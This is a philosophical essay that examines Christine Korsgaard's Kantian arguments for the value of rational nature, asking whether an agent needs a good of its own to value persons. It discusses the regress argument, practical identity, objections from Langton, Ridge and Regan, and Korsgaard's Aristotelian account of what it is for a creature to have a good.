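# Whether valuing rational nature presupposes being a creature with a good of its own

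## The question and the Kantian ideas behind it

Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) held that every rational being is an end in itself, meaning that it counts for its own sake and nobody may treat it merely as a means. The principle he drew from this, the Formula of Humanity, attracts most of his philosophical admirers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy*. It requires us to respect rational nature, the capacity to set ends and choose actions for reasons. In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant warned against deriving the moral law from anything peculiar to human beings, such as their feelings and propensities, because a duty has to hold for all rational beings.

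Yet Kant's modern defenders start from the choices of animals with bodily needs, such as someone who wants lunch or wants a pain to stop and thinks this worth acting on. The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard argued in *Fellow Creatures* (2004) that it is no accident that the choosers in these examples are animals. She held that when we treat our own ends as worth pursuing, we value ourselves partly as animals, that is, as creatures with a good of their own, for whom things can go well or badly. Other animals also have a good of their own, so she concluded that they too are ends in themselves.

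Perhaps the argument does not need an animal, and would work just as well for a being that reasons and chooses but for which nothing could go well or badly. Kant left room for something close to such a being. He remarks in the *Groundwork* that every rational being must wish to be entirely free of inclinations, and he puts a lawgiver "without need" at the head of his ideal moral community. (His translator Allen Wood notes that Kant was milder elsewhere, calling natural inclinations good and the wish to root them out futile and harmful.) A being without needs could still have a good, since a god might need nothing and still enjoy itself. But Kant fairly clearly saw hunger as something that happens to a rational being, and thought that the authority of morality does not depend on it.

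### The Formula of Humanity

The formula requires us to use humanity, in our own person and in everyone else's, "always at the same time as end and never merely as means". "Humanity" here is a technical term that does not refer to the species. As Wood explains, Kant distinguished three predispositions in human beings. Animality covers the instincts for survival, procreation and company. Humanity is the rational capacity to set ends, find means to them and organise them into a whole, which we call happiness. Personality is the capacity to give ourselves moral laws and answer for keeping them. An angel or a Martian that set itself ends would have humanity in this sense. Kant's scheme therefore separates our animal nature from what the formula protects, and Korsgaard's argument calls that separation into question. The line between humanity and personality is also not entirely clear, because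 Kant later writes that humanity has dignity insofar as it is capable of morality, which sounds more like personality than the bare capacity to set ends.

An end, in the ordinary sense, is something a person tries to bring about, such as losing weight. Persons already exist, so they cannot be ends in that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares them with the end of self-preservation, which nobody sets out to produce and which mostly works as a limit, for example by keeping people from picking fights with mobsters. Other persons limit what we may do in a similar way. Kant says that anything with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, while a person has dignity and no equivalent. We owe even the most vicious people respect, because this respect doesn't depend on how well someone performs, as our respect for a skilled basketball player does.

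Kant's example of the lying promise shows what the formula forbids. A man who needs money promises to repay a loan, knowing that he will never be able to and that nobody would lend to him without the promise. Kant first objects that if everyone in distress did this, no one would believe such promises and the trick would stop working. Under the Formula of Humanity, the wrong lies in what the man does to the lender. She thinks she is making a loan but is in fact parting with her money for good, and she has no chance to agree to that because the plan works only as long as she does not know about it. On Korsgaard's literal reading of this point, people who are forced or deceived *could not possibly* consent, since such actions by their nature give them no opportunity to.

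Using people is not wrong in itself. A passenger who uses a taxi driver as a means of transport does him no wrong if she pays the agreed fare, because he can agree to the whole transaction.

The formula also asks us to help others. Kant argues that someone who never harmed or helped anybody would still fall short, because if another person is an end in itself, then that person's ends must, as far as possible, be mine too. He also observes that all human beings have their own happiness as a natural end. Here a good of one's own starts to look relevant. We can describe what is wrong with the lying promise without mentioning that the lender can suffer, but it is harder to say what helping someone would amount to if nothing could go well or badly for them. Such a being might still have projects that others could further.

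### Realism and constructivism about value

Kant's defence of the formula is brief. A categorical imperative is a command that binds us whatever we want. If there is one, he reasons, something must have absolute worth. The things we desire do not have it, because they would be worth nothing if nobody wanted them, but rational nature does. He adds that each human being necessarily thinks of his own existence as an end in itself, and that every other rational being does the same on the same grounds.

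Philosophers disagree about what sort of claim this is. Realists about value hold that some things have value whether or not anyone values them, and that good moral thinking discovers which. On this reading, Kant says that rational nature has an objective, intrinsic worth, and the moral law spells out how to treat the beings that have it. Constructivists hold that values come from the activity or standpoint of valuing beings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) reports how Korsgaard distinguishes the two views. Both camps can agree that moral questions have correct answers and that there are correct procedures for reaching them. Realists think the procedures are correct because they track independent moral facts, while constructivists think the answers are correct because the procedures yield them, much as a bill is law because the legislature passed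 it.

Korsgaard (2012), in *A Kantian Case for Animal Rights*, gives two reasons for rejecting the realist reading of Kant. The weaker is that intrinsic worth does not explain why we should respect anybody's *choices*. A community might cherish and protect a prince, or a child it believes to be the embodiment of a god, as a precious object, yet never let him do anything he chooses. Her main reason is that Kant denied that human beings have any direct insight into the nature of things through which they could know which entities are intrinsically valuable. A claim that goes beyond experience must instead be justified as a presupposition of rational activity itself. Korsgaard therefore looks for the worth of persons among the presuppositions of choice. The best-known result is her regress argument, which reasons from the goodness of a chosen end back to the value of the one who chooses it.

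This is why the puzzle about the animal is a particular problem for the constructivist. A realist can say that we perceive the worth of persons. An agent of any kind might then perceive it, much as it might see that a proof is valid, and the worth would be there whether or not the agent had needs. The realist still has to say which feature of persons carries the worth, but that is a question about the thing perceived. A constructivist has only the commitments that agents take on when they value things, so worth attaches to rational nature if agents value themselves purely as rational, and more widely if they value themselves as creatures with a good. Korsgaard insists that the fact that rational beings make the presupposition does not settle how they value themselves, because they are not merely rational beings. And if an agent has never taken anything to matter on its own account, it is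 unclear whether an argument of this type can even begin.

A case from Langton (2007) illustrates the realist's advantage. Maria values neither other things nor herself, finds herself superfluous, and wonders whether her life is worth living. Rae Langton holds that the value of humanity does not depend on anyone's choosing it, and a realist of this kind can readily say that Maria has value in herself. A constructivist who traces a person's worth to her own valuing has to explain how Maria can have value when she values nothing.

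This dispute remains unsettled. Several critics think that Korsgaard relies on an unstated realist premise about the value of humanity, and scholars still dispute whether Kant was a constructivist. Kantian constructivists hold that any valuing agent is committed to some moral values, while Humean constructivists hold that this depends on what the agent already values. Sharon Street, who has defended the Humean view, accepts that there could be a perfectly coherent Caligula who aims to maximise suffering and has every reason, given his own values, to torture people. If she is right, no argument from the bare fact of valuing can commit every agent to respect for persons, whether or not it appeals to our animal nature.

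### Kant on the other animals

Kant thought that we have duties regarding animals but none to them, a position philosophers call the indirect-duty view. The *Groundwork* classes beings without reason as things, which have only a relative worth as means. The later *Metaphysics of Morals* says that a human being has duties only to human beings, in passages that *Duties regarding animals* (Denis 2011) describes as some of the most criticised in the book. Kant's reason is that a duty to someone is a constraint that their will places on us, and an animal has no will that can make laws for us. He nonetheless thought that we must kill animals quickly and without pain, must not work them beyond their strength, and should be grateful to an old horse or dog for its service. He also abhorred painful experiments done for mere speculation when there was another way to find out. He thought we owe all of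 this to ourselves, because cruelty dulls our sympathy with suffering, and we need that sympathy in our dealings with people.

As Korsgaard points out, Kant starts from animals' inability to place us under obligations and infers that they lack the value of an end in itself, rather than starting from their low value and inferring that we owe them nothing. Showing that a being can have a claim on us without making laws for us would therefore remove his reason for denying that animals are ends in themselves.

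### The valued, the valuer and what valuing presupposes

"Does the argument need the animal?" combines two questions that can have different answers: whether the being we value must have a good of its own, and whether the being that does the valuing must have one.

We can imagine an angel that sets itself ends and keeps its word, but that nothing could benefit or harm. If the angel is the lender in Kant's example, and lying to it would wrong it, then a being can be an end in itself without having a good. If the angel is instead the borrower, the question is whether it could work out, from its own choosing alone, that it must not deceive a human lender. This second case tests whether a being needs a good of its own in order to value rational nature. Kantians take such cases seriously. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts reflection on possible non-human persons, including artificial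 agents, God, angels and aliens, as a proper part of moral metaphysics.

A philosopher could hold that only needy creatures can reach the Formula of Humanity, but that the formula protects the angel as well. Another could hold that only creatures with a good are worth valuing, and that the angel can see this. The question of who can value rational nature is easy to confuse with the question of who is worth valuing, because Korsgaard's argument begins with a person valuing herself, where the valuer and the valued are the same individual. They are different individuals only when the argument moves on to other people.

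Kantians can also appeal to neediness without counting it as part of what we value. Onora O'Neill, another constructivist, starts from the fact that human reasoners are finite, vulnerable and dependent on one another, with no instinct or providence to coordinate them. They therefore need principles they can all share. This rules out coercion and deceit, because they cannot all share a principle that destroys the agency of some. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents her account, vulnerability explains why these reasoners need common principles. This leaves open whether someone must be vulnerable to be worth respecting.

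"Presuppose" also needs care, because it has two senses. In the logical sense, a woman who asks a shopkeeper for her change presupposes that she has paid. She may not think about having paid, but her request would make no sense if she denied it. People also use the word for whatever has to happen before someone can do something. In this sense, learning arithmetic may presuppose counting on one's fingers or something similar, even though no theorem of arithmetic is about fingers.

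Korsgaard claims that, as a matter of logic, a person who pursues her ends as good has thereby taken herself to matter and cannot coherently deny it. Kant expressly leaves how pleasure gives rise to desire, and desire to action, to the empirical study of the mind. Even if human beings learn to care about persons only because somebody fed them when they were small and hungry, that would only explain how we come to value persons. Someone who thinks the valuer must have a good of its own has to show that valuing persons makes no sense for an agent that was never hungry.

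Even a logical presupposition may be false. The woman in the shop, for example, may have forgotten to pay. Kant calls it a "postulate" that all rational beings regard themselves as ends on the same grounds, and promises to prove it in the last part of his book. Korsgaard asks only what choice presupposes. She grants that these presuppositions, once corrected to include animals, might be impossible to validate, though she does not believe they are.

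## From choosing an end to valuing one's own rational nature

Korsgaard first set out her argument in her 1986 paper *Kant's Formula of Humanity*. She starts from a person deciding to do something. Most of our ends are just things we happen to want, and in her view these are not good in themselves. Yet a rational person pursues an end only if they think it good. Korsgaard explains this by saying that we credit ourselves with the power to make our ends good by rationally choosing them. In doing so, she argues, we attribute a fundamental kind of value to ourselves.

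### The regress argument

Samuel Kahn, in *Korsgaard's Expanded Regress Argument* (2023), breaks the argument into steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. Whenever a rational agent chooses an end, she takes it to be objectively good.
2. Nothing would be objectively good if there were no rational beings.
3. She must therefore take her own capacity for rational choice to be unconditionally good, since the goodness of her ends depends on it.
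4. If she takes this capacity to be unconditionally good, she ought to treat it as an end in itself wherever she finds it.
5. So rational agents ought always to treat humanity as an end in itself.

Korsgaard calls a thing "objectively good" if it is good unconditionally, or if it is good on some condition and that condition is met. Langton, in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, finds this usage odd. If strawberry ice cream is good only when I like it, then my liking it makes it objectively good in Korsgaard's sense, although this is a textbook case of subjectivism.

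Even so, premise 1 is a strong claim about choosers. Korsgaard holds it because she thinks that to act under the direction of reason is to pursue what is objectively good, and that anyone who acts takes herself to be doing this. On her view, a man who says that his end is bad and that he doesn't care must be confused or lying, perhaps to himself. Many philosophers disagree. Some think we can knowingly choose the lesser of two goods, and others think we can choose an end without thinking it good at all.

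Korsgaard defends premise 2 by appealing to the limits of our knowledge. Even if goodness were a property of things, like radioactivity, we have no Geiger counter for it, as Kahn puts it. We can tell only that some things are good or bad for us. In her later work she ties goodness to all sentient beings, not only rational ones, which makes room for the other animals. Ridge (2005), in *Why Must We Treat Humanity with Respect?*, replies that one can reject premise 2 without believing in any mysterious property. Simon Blackburn, for example, treats moral judgments as expressions of attitudes. Someone who holds his view can say that relieving pain is good whether or not anybody chooses it, and thereby express support for relieving pain in either case.

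Kahn illustrates the regress, which comes in at premise 3, with a woman who decides to eat a piece of chocolate. By premise 1, she takes eating it to be good. Eating chocolate is not good under all conditions, so she must think that it is good on some condition that now holds. The nearest condition is that she wants it, but wanting something is not enough, since a man with gout may crave red meat that will make him worse off. She must therefore suppose that satisfying this want will contribute to her happiness. On Kant's view, her happiness is good only if she deserves it, and she deserves it only if she has a good will, meaning a will that chooses as morality requires. A good will needs no further condition, so the regress stops there. In taking the chocolate to be good, the woman has presupposed that she has a good will and that a good will is good unconditionally.

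Korsgaard still has to get from the value of a good will to the value of the bare capacity for rational choice. She regards a good will as that capacity perfected, or successfully exercised. This step is weak. Kahn observes that perfect things of a kind do not always have the same value as other things of that kind, and Langton notes that a villain has humanity but lacks a good will. Kahn also doubts that imperfect reasoners must presuppose what perfect ones do. For a twelfth-century theologian who believed that God had made some things good in themselves, it might be more rational, given that belief, to attribute the goodness of his ends to the ends themselves than to his own power of choice.

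Langton distinguishes three ways the value of happiness might depend on a good will: happiness might be useful to the good will, deserved by it, or good because the good will chooses it. She thinks Kant mainly had desert in mind, while Korsgaard relies on choice. If happiness is good because we deserve it, the regress leads to moral goodness, which not everyone has. If it is good because we choose it, the regress leads more naturally to the power of choice, but happiness then loses its value for anyone who does not choose it. Langton's Maria, who valued nothing, did not value being happy, yet it would surely have been good for her to be happy.

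A good of one's own enters this chain in the middle. The woman's desire for the chocolate and the prospect of being happier after eating it give her something to choose. Her rational choice comes at the end of the chain and, on Korsgaard's account, gives the chocolate its worth. Korsgaard could therefore start from appetite in 1986 and still draw a conclusion about rational nature alone. But she says only that *most* of our ends are objects of inclination. A man who repays a debt because he promised to may have no appetite for doing so and may be worse off afterwards, yet he too thinks his end is good. In his case, the regress would have to go from the end to the will without passing through his happiness.

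Kant may not have argued this way. In *Value without regress*, Timmermann (2006) holds that the relevant passage of the *Groundwork* only surveys the candidates for an objective end and contains no regress from one condition to another. He also denies that Kant thought persons special because they confer value on what they choose. If he is right, Korsgaard cannot rely on Kant's authority for her argument.

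### The argument from practical identity

Korsgaard rebuilt the argument in *The Sources of Normativity*, lectures from 1992 published as a book in 1996. She begins with the fact that human beings can step back from their desires, while other animals, she says, simply act on theirs. A person can notice a desire and ask whether it is really a reason to act. Once she asks, she cannot go forward without an answer. She finds one by testing the desire against a principle that expresses how she thinks of herself. Korsgaard calls this self-conception a practical identity, "a description under which you value yourself" and find your life worth living. Being a friend, a member of a religion or a psychiatrist can be such an identity. A psychiatrist tempted to repeat what a patient told her may refuse because psychiatrists do not do that.

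Korsgaard admits that this does not yet amount to morality, because practical identities differ from person to person. A woman who thinks of herself as the steward of her own interests will be an egoist. Korsgaard therefore separates two principles that Kant treated as one. The categorical imperative, in her narrow use of the term, requires only that a free will act on some law, while the moral law requires it to act on principles that all rational beings could agree to live by together. She thinks the structure of choice gives us the first, but that we need a further step to reach the second.

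To get there she considers someone who insists that people need ties to particular families and communities and that life is meaningless without them. He is then making a plea for all human beings, as animals that need to live in communities, rather than speaking merely as a member of his own. His own ties now bind him partly because he thinks this need matters. Korsgaard then generalizes this. Human beings need some practical identity, because without one they would have no reasons and could not act. Anyone who acts must treat this need as important, and so must value herself as the kind of being that has it. Stern (2011) summarizes the argument in *The Value of Humanity*. To act, you must take some impulse to be a reason, and this requires a practical identity that the impulse fits. You cannot hold any particular identity without also identifying yourself as human, and that involves valuing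 your humanity.

Korsgaard describes the being in this argument as an animal with a need, but the need is for reasons. Anything that had to reflect before acting would have that need, whether or not it could be hungry or in pain, so the argument does not yet depend on the being's animal nature.

She calls this a transcendental argument. Such an argument starts from something a sceptic can hardly deny, in this case that we act, and works back to what makes it possible. She concludes that we find ourselves valuable and that "therefore, of course, we are valuable." Readers may well object to the "therefore". She answers that value is accessible only from the standpoint of someone deciding what to do, and that looking for it from outside is like opening a man's skull to find the colours he sees. Stern thinks this reply is fair if we grant her rejection of realism. The philosopher John Skorupski,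 whom Stern quotes, is not persuaded even that we must *take* ourselves to be important. He says there might still be valuable things to do even if humanity were worthless.

Ridge thinks the problem is that "practical identity" has two meanings here. It can mean a description under which I value myself, or a description of what makes me able to value anything. Being human, in Kant's sense of being able to reflect and choose, plausibly fits the second meaning, but it doesn't follow that it fits the first. A utilitarian who cares only about pleasure reflects and chooses like anybody else, but he values pleasure rather than people, and values himself at most as a means to it. Sharon Street, the Humean constructivist, also rejects Korsgaard's step to the value of humanity.

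### Whether a condition of value must itself be valuable

Both versions of the argument go from "my choosing makes things good" to "I am good", or at least to "I must value myself". Langton thinks an unsympathetic reader could see the argument as a series of non sequiturs. I might think that what I do is rational without thinking that my ends are good. I might think my ends are good without believing that I have the power to make them good, or believe that I have this power but that no one else does. I could even grant that other people have it without thinking that they have intrinsic worth, and I could think that they have intrinsic worth when they have none.

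Langton illustrates the general point with everyday examples. People who paint things blue need not be blue. War can produce good poets and chicken manure can produce good roses, so the source of something good may itself be bad. Langton admits that the comparison may be too hasty, and cites Allen Wood, who distinguishes the source of a good thing's existence from the source of its goodness. Manure helps produce roses, but it does not make them good. Wood thinks authority is a better parallel. If we treat someone's recommendations as authoritative, we must respect that person's authority. But we defer to her because she already has authority. The parallel therefore suits a realist like Wood better than it suits Korsgaard, who cannot say that we had worth all along.

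Wood's distinction between the source of a thing's goodness and the source of its existence does not answer one of Ridge's examples. Someone could hold that things are good only because somebody has an inclination for them, and also that the inclinations themselves are bad. Some of the Stoics came close to this view, and so did Kant in his remark about wishing to be free of inclinations. On this view, inclinations are the source of a thing's goodness and not just of its existence. In the chocolate example, likewise, the woman's craving is one of the conditions that make eating the chocolate good, but nobody concludes that cravings are good in themselves. A defender of Korsgaard can reply that a craving is not the *last* condition, and that only the last one must be valuable. But it is not obvious why coming last should matter, and Ridge finds no clear justification for this step.

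Ridge also compares the regress to arguments for God's existence that start with the premise that everything has a cause and end with a first cause that has none. Korsgaard similarly seems to start with the claim that all value depends on choice and end with something whose value depends on nothing. In 1986 she was inclined to think that humanity has something like intrinsic value, but she later decided that its value, too, comes from valuing. This removes the inconsistency but weakens her conclusion, which is now only that nobody can value anything else without valuing herself.

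Donald Regan makes a different attack. In *How to Be a Moorean* (2003), he defends G. E. Moore's realism, on which things can be good whether or not anybody cares about them. In *The Value of Rational Nature* (2002), he doubts that rational choice could matter as Kantians say it does unless something is good independently of it. If nothing is good before we choose it, we have nothing to get right, and it is hard to see why anyone should revere a power to pick ends arbitrarily. If some things are already good, then choosing well consists in responding to them, and rational nature is valuable because it lets us do this.

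A Kantian can answer that people do choose wrongly, as the borrower does when he adopts a principle that could not be a law for everyone. But testing principles in this way rules ends out and seldom gives us a reason to choose one. In the chocolate case, the reason to choose the end is that the woman wants it and will be happier for it. If Korsgaard rejects Regan's independent goods, her best reply to the charge of arbitrariness may be that we have a good of our own to guide our choices.

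Korsgaard (2021), in *Valuing Our Humanity*, answers the objection about conditions by giving up the general principle that whatever makes things valuable must itself be valuable. We value different kinds of thing in different ways, and the normal way to value people is to confer value on what they choose or what interests them. A woman who values her brother takes his projects seriously because they are his. When she treats her own interests as worth pursuing just because they are hers, she is valuing herself in the same way. The examples of blue paint and manure therefore don't affect the argument, because valuing one's ends in this way is already a case of valuing oneself, and no inference from one to the other is needed.

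This argument is better than the original, but it depends on the words "for no further reason". Someone who pursues her ends because they seem good to her for other reasons need not be valuing herself at all. One of Korsgaard's own examples, which Ridge quotes for a different purpose, is awkward for the argument. A mountain climber can explain why she climbs by citing the wide views and the overcoming of fear, and according to Korsgaard she does not think her desire alone makes the climb worthwhile. Ridge remarks that this looks like the opposite of what the regress argument says. Korsgaard could reply, perhaps rightly, that views and courage matter because they matter to people like the climber, but the climber need not believe this in order to climb.

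The new reply works best for ends like relief from a headache. A man who takes an aspirin can give little reason for wanting the pain to stop except that it is his head that hurts, and he thinks that reason is enough. These are also the cases where it is clearest that the person choosing the end has a good of his own.

### Why not value only one's own humanity?

Even if each of us must value her own rational nature, it is not clear why she must value anyone else's. Ridge puts the worry in terms of reasons that belong to particular agents. I must regard my humanity as good-to-me, and consistency requires me to admit that you must regard yours as good-to-you, but this does not yet give either of us a reason to care about the other.

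Korsgaard's early answer, which Kahn quotes in *Reassessing the foundation of Korsgaard's approach to ethics*, was that someone who privileges his own reasons acts as if a reason had special weight because it was *his* rather than because it was a human being's. That contradicts the idea that his humanity gives his desires their force. In *The Sources of Normativity* she was more cautious. She wrote that consistency can make me admit that your desires are reasons for you, but cannot make me share those reasons or treat your humanity as binding on me. She therefore argued separately in that book that reasons are public by nature.

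In *Valuing Our Humanity*, Korsgaard takes another approach and distinguishes two things we might mean by valuing our humanity. We might mean that it is a valuable property, as intelligence is. A woman who values her intelligence may avoid drugs that damage the brain and do math problems to keep sharp, apparently without caring about anyone else's intelligence. (Korsgaard is not quite sure even of this, because Sir Walter Elliot, the vain baronet in Jane Austen's *Persuasion*, prides himself on his looks and also tends to like good-looking people.) Or we might mean that humanity gives whoever has it a normative standing, as citizenship does. If I say that I may vote here because I am a citizen, you can reply that you are one too, so you may also vote. I could not sensibly claim that my citizenship carries this right and yours does not.

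Korsgaard thinks Kant had standing in mind. The cherished prince whom nobody allows to choose anything has a valuable property but no standing. On Korsgaard's reading, Kant asks what entitles us to treat our ends as good and answers that it is our humanity, which makes each of us a legislator in the kingdom of ends, the ideal community of all rational beings. If rational choice were only a valuable property, its value would explain why people should protect and develop it, but not why the things they choose have value.

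The comparison also neatly explains our duties to others. Forcing someone is like taking away his vote, and deceiving him is like tampering with his ballot. Kant's duties to oneself fit less well. He forbids drunkenness because it leaves us unable to act rationally, and suicide because it throws away something precious. In both cases he seems to be protecting a property, and Korsgaard wonders why a person's standing should not let her confer value on her own death. Korsgaard keeps the duty to avoid excess drink, on the ground that legislators should not go drunk to the polls, but she does not defend the ban on suicide.

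This account of standing does not mention a good of one's own, so an agent for which nothing could go well or badly might also have standing. But standing does not determine what to choose, just as a right to vote does not determine what to vote for. Korsgaard says that standing leaves out the thought that what is good for us is worth choosing in the first place, and she extends this thought to the other animals.

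As an answer to the egoist, the comparison seems to assume too much. It is absurd to tell a fellow citizen "Your citizenship doesn't count" because one constitution covers both people and gives the vote to citizens as such. But a Norwegian who can vote in Norway because she is a citizen there can accept that a Japanese man can vote in Japan on the same grounds, and still deny that he has any say in Norwegian elections. An egoist can likewise grant that all rational beings may legislate, each over their own conduct, and deny that anyone else's laws bind him. Korsgaard had earlier said that consistency could not exclude this position. The comparison refutes someone who claims to be the only legislator, but not an egoist of this kind.

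Korsgaard has two ways of arguing that we all live under shared laws. The first appeals to the last part of the *Groundwork*, where Kant describes us as members of an "intelligible world" that gives laws to the world of the senses. She takes this to be the proof he promised for his "postulate" about how rational beings regard themselves, though she concedes that one might raise many concerns about whether it works. The second appeals to what we do when we choose. She says that in choosing an end, we expect others not to interfere and even to help us when we are in need. Making such a claim on others does presuppose a law that holds for both parties.

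Not every choice seems to involve such a claim. In Korsgaard's own example, a person who decides to write a book commits herself to working on it even on days when she would rather not, and she can free herself only by changing her mind about whether the book is worth writing. Her commitment is a kind of law, but it governs only her. The woman eating chocolate alone in her kitchen also seems to legislate only for herself. If someone snatched the chocolate, she would protest and probably appeal to a rule she thought bound them both, but that rule would come from her protest, not from her decision to eat the chocolate.

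## What it is for a creature to have a good

The man with the headache wants the pain to stop because that would be good for him. Korsgaard's theory of what "good for him" means, which she draws from Aristotle, begins with a puzzle about a word.

We call knives, teachers and weather good. We also speak of a person's good, meaning what is worth having for its own sake. Korsgaard (2020), in *The Origin of the Good and Our Animal Nature*, asks why we use the same word for both. We evaluate a car by asking how well it does what cars are for, but a life isn't for anything. This is a problem for the answer most people would give, that when we talk about someone's good we are evaluating his life in much the same way. If we then say that a good life is one that contains things worth having for their own sake, our explanation is circular. G. E. Moore concluded that goodness is a simple property, like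 redness, and that we know by intuition which things have it, but Korsgaard thinks we can explain more than that.

### From knives to people

A knife is for cutting, so a good knife is sharp, and whatever keeps it sharp is good for it. Korsgaard calls this functional good in *Animal Selves and the Good*, which shares material with her 2018 book *Fellow Creatures*. A whetstone is good for a knife in this sense, but not from the knife's point of view, because a knife has none and gets its function from us. She develops the idea that a tool's function comes from its users in *Selections from The Natural History of the Good*, parts of a book manuscript from 2025, where she compares tools to prosthetic devices. A hammer must be heavy enough to drive a nail but light enough to swing, and the lightness helps the carpenter rather than the hammering. Even the heavy head is a virtue only for creatures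 with arms and hands.

Although nobody designed plants for a purpose, Aristotle thought that we can regard any organism as having a function, which is to maintain its own form. By a thing's form he meant the arrangement of parts that enables it to work, as the arrangement of walls, roof and door enables a house to give shelter. Living things are made of fragile materials that constantly wear out, so they turn food into new parts, and they also produce others of their kind. Rain and sunshine are good for a plant because they help it do this. Unlike a knife, which someone else has to sharpen, a plant maintains itself, and it does little else. But rain is still good for the plant only in the functional sense.

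Unlike a plant, a rabbit perceives its surroundings and acts on what it perceives. Korsgaard uses "animal" for any organism that lives like this, which leaves out some that biologists include, such as sponges. To survive this way, the rabbit needs perceptions with valence, a felt positive or negative character. It has to find grass appetising and the smell of a fox alarming. So the rabbit feels its own condition as good or bad, and it acts to keep that condition good. Food and safety are therefore not only functionally good for the rabbit but also final goods, worth pursuing for their own sake from its point of view. Korsgaard holds that such goods came into the world with animals.

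How well an animal must understand what it is after is a matter of degree. A simple fish that keeps biting at floating tinsel may be trying to eat or may just be snapping at something bright, and to the fish there is probably little difference. A cleverer fish that stops biting when it finds the tinsel is inedible was trying to eat.

Human beings have bodies to maintain too, but they also have practical identities, such as being a friend or a psychiatrist, which they maintain by acting as those identities require. Korsgaard's lecture handout *The Human Good* describes the human part of our function as making "something worthwhile of yourself". This can conflict with what is good for us as animals, as when a doctor damages her health by working through an epidemic, and Korsgaard leaves it to each person to settle such conflicts. According to Sebo's *Review of Fellow Creatures* (2019), rational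 beings explicitly endorse what is good for them, while other sentient beings do so implicitly. A rabbit, for example, implicitly endorses the grass by going for it.

### Tethered value and the argument against Moore

If final goods exist only because creatures pursue them, then every final good is some creature's good. Korsgaard calls such value "tethered", meaning that nothing can be good without being good for someone, or important without being important to someone.

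She denies that this makes value merely relative. Your recovery from an illness is good for you, and it might also be something that everybody must agree is worth bringing about. It would then be good from everyone's point of view, which is what she means by absolutely good. To establish this, she has to show that your recovery is good from other people's points of view too, a task she calls a tall order and does not attempt in *Animal Selves and the Good*. She cannot just say that it is simply a good thing when people get what is good for them, because that would be untethered value again.

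Tethering also makes it hard to rank creatures. If someone says that human beings matter more than rabbits, Korsgaard asks to whom they matter more. Her *Precis of Fellow Creatures* (2022) rejects the common view that art, music and science make our lives better than other animals' lives. That view makes sense if music is good in itself and a creature does better by having access to more such things. But if music is good only because it satisfies something in us, a rabbit is no worse off for not caring about it.

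Moore's view is the main rival. In *Principia Ethica* (1903) he held that "good for me" could mean only that something is good and I have it, or that it is good that I have it. Both readings explain "good for me" in terms of plain goodness. The 2025 manuscript argues against each.

On the first reading, everything depends on what "having" means. We have a house by owning it and a football by controlling it, but nobody has a friendship or a pleasant afternoon in that way. These things are not lying about like plots of land for someone to claim. Nor is having a good thing always good for the one who has it. A carrot is good for a rabbit because it answers to a rabbit's nutritional needs. If carrots were good in themselves, and anything good was good for whoever had it, a carrot would be good for a cat too. Friendship is similarly good for people but not for a solitary animal like a tortoise.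 Moore might object that a tortoise cannot make friends, but Korsgaard thinks this just admits that friendship does not answer to anything in a tortoise's nature. (In fairness to tortoises, she mentions Mzee, a captive male whom an orphaned baby hippopotamus befriended. Apparently they eat, swim and sleep together.)

The carrot example is a weaker objection to Moore than it seems. A follower of Moore need not think that carrots are good in themselves. He can say that a carrot gives the rabbit something that is good in itself, such as an enjoyable meal, and gives the cat nothing of the kind. Friendship is a better test, because Moore did count it as good in itself. His follower can say that an animal's nature determines which good things it can take part in, without making those things good. The facts about Mzee fit either view. If life with the hippopotamus was good for him, a Moorean will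 say that he gained something valuable that most tortoises never get, while Korsgaard will say that it suited something in him that nobody expected to find in a tortoise.

On the second reading, we can ask why it is good that I have friends. The natural answer is that it is good *for me*, but then Moore has explained nothing. Officially he held that there is no reason why such things are good and that we simply see that they are, so he could not say when having something is good. A less strict follower could say that having friends is good because it brings joy, an experience we can describe without mentioning what is good for anyone. Korsgaard would presumably answer that joy matters only because it is somebody's.

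She explains the idea with Aristotle's remark that a dead hand is not really a hand, since it cannot grip or write. A hand has to be connected to someone's arm and nerves to be a hand. Likewise, she thinks, a thing has to stand in the right relation to someone to be a good. The comparison makes her view clearer but does not support it, because Moore would deny that goods are like hands.

### Two kinds of priority

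Korsgaard concludes, against Moore, that being good for someone has *ontological* priority, meaning that whatever is good is good because it is good for someone. A second claim in the manuscript concerns *normative* priority. That grass is good for rabbits is, by itself, only a fact about grass and rabbits. It is a reason only from the standpoint of an agent who is deciding what to aim at.

She adapts an idea from the political philosopher John Rawls. For Rawls, the concept of justice names the problem of how to distribute the benefits and burdens of living together, and theories of justice are rival solutions to it. She says the concept of the good likewise names the problem of which ends to pursue. When we call an end good without adding "for" anyone, we mean that we have decided it is worth pursuing, at least if we can do so by acting rightly.

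Being good for someone is therefore necessary but not sufficient for being good. A steely heart and a steady aim are good for a man who hopes to be a professional assassin, but we have no reason to help him acquire them. Korsgaard says we have to swallow the two ideas together, "in a single spoonful".

The two kinds of priority assign different roles to the one who has the good and the one who acts on it. One person can fill both roles, as when a hungry woman decides to have lunch. But when a father decides that his daughter needs a coat, he is deciding about her good. Neither claim of priority requires him to have a good of his own, even if he does.

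Korsgaard's account of how valuing began is less neutral on this point. In the manuscript, the standpoint that gives goods their force belongs to "creatures who see some things as worth aiming at". In *On Having a Good* (2014), she wrote that valuing comes before value, because final goods exist only where some things necessarily strike agents as things to pursue. In her account, things strike an animal this way because it has its own condition to look after. That explains how agents like us came to value anything, but it doesn't show that no agent could come to value things in another way.

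### Do organisms have functions?

All of this rests on the claim that organisms have functions, but many people think that Darwin discredited the idea of natural purposes. In *The Pufendorf Lectures* (2013), Korsgaard set out to defend a conception of the good that is compatible with a naturalistic view of the world. Her reliance on functions is awkward because she accuses those who rank human beings above the other animals of relying on an antiquated picture of a purposeful universe, and she raises this objection against herself.

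Part of it is easy to answer. The handout distinguishes a thing's purpose, which is what it does, from its function, which is how it does it. The purposes of a radio include broadcasting music and reporting the news. Its function is, roughly, to make electromagnetic waves audible. A thing can have a characteristic way of working without anyone having intended it, and the theory of evolution explains how self-maintaining things can arise without a designer. (Korsgaard does not keep to this distinction. Elsewhere she says that the function of a knife is cutting, which by the handout's definition is its purpose.)

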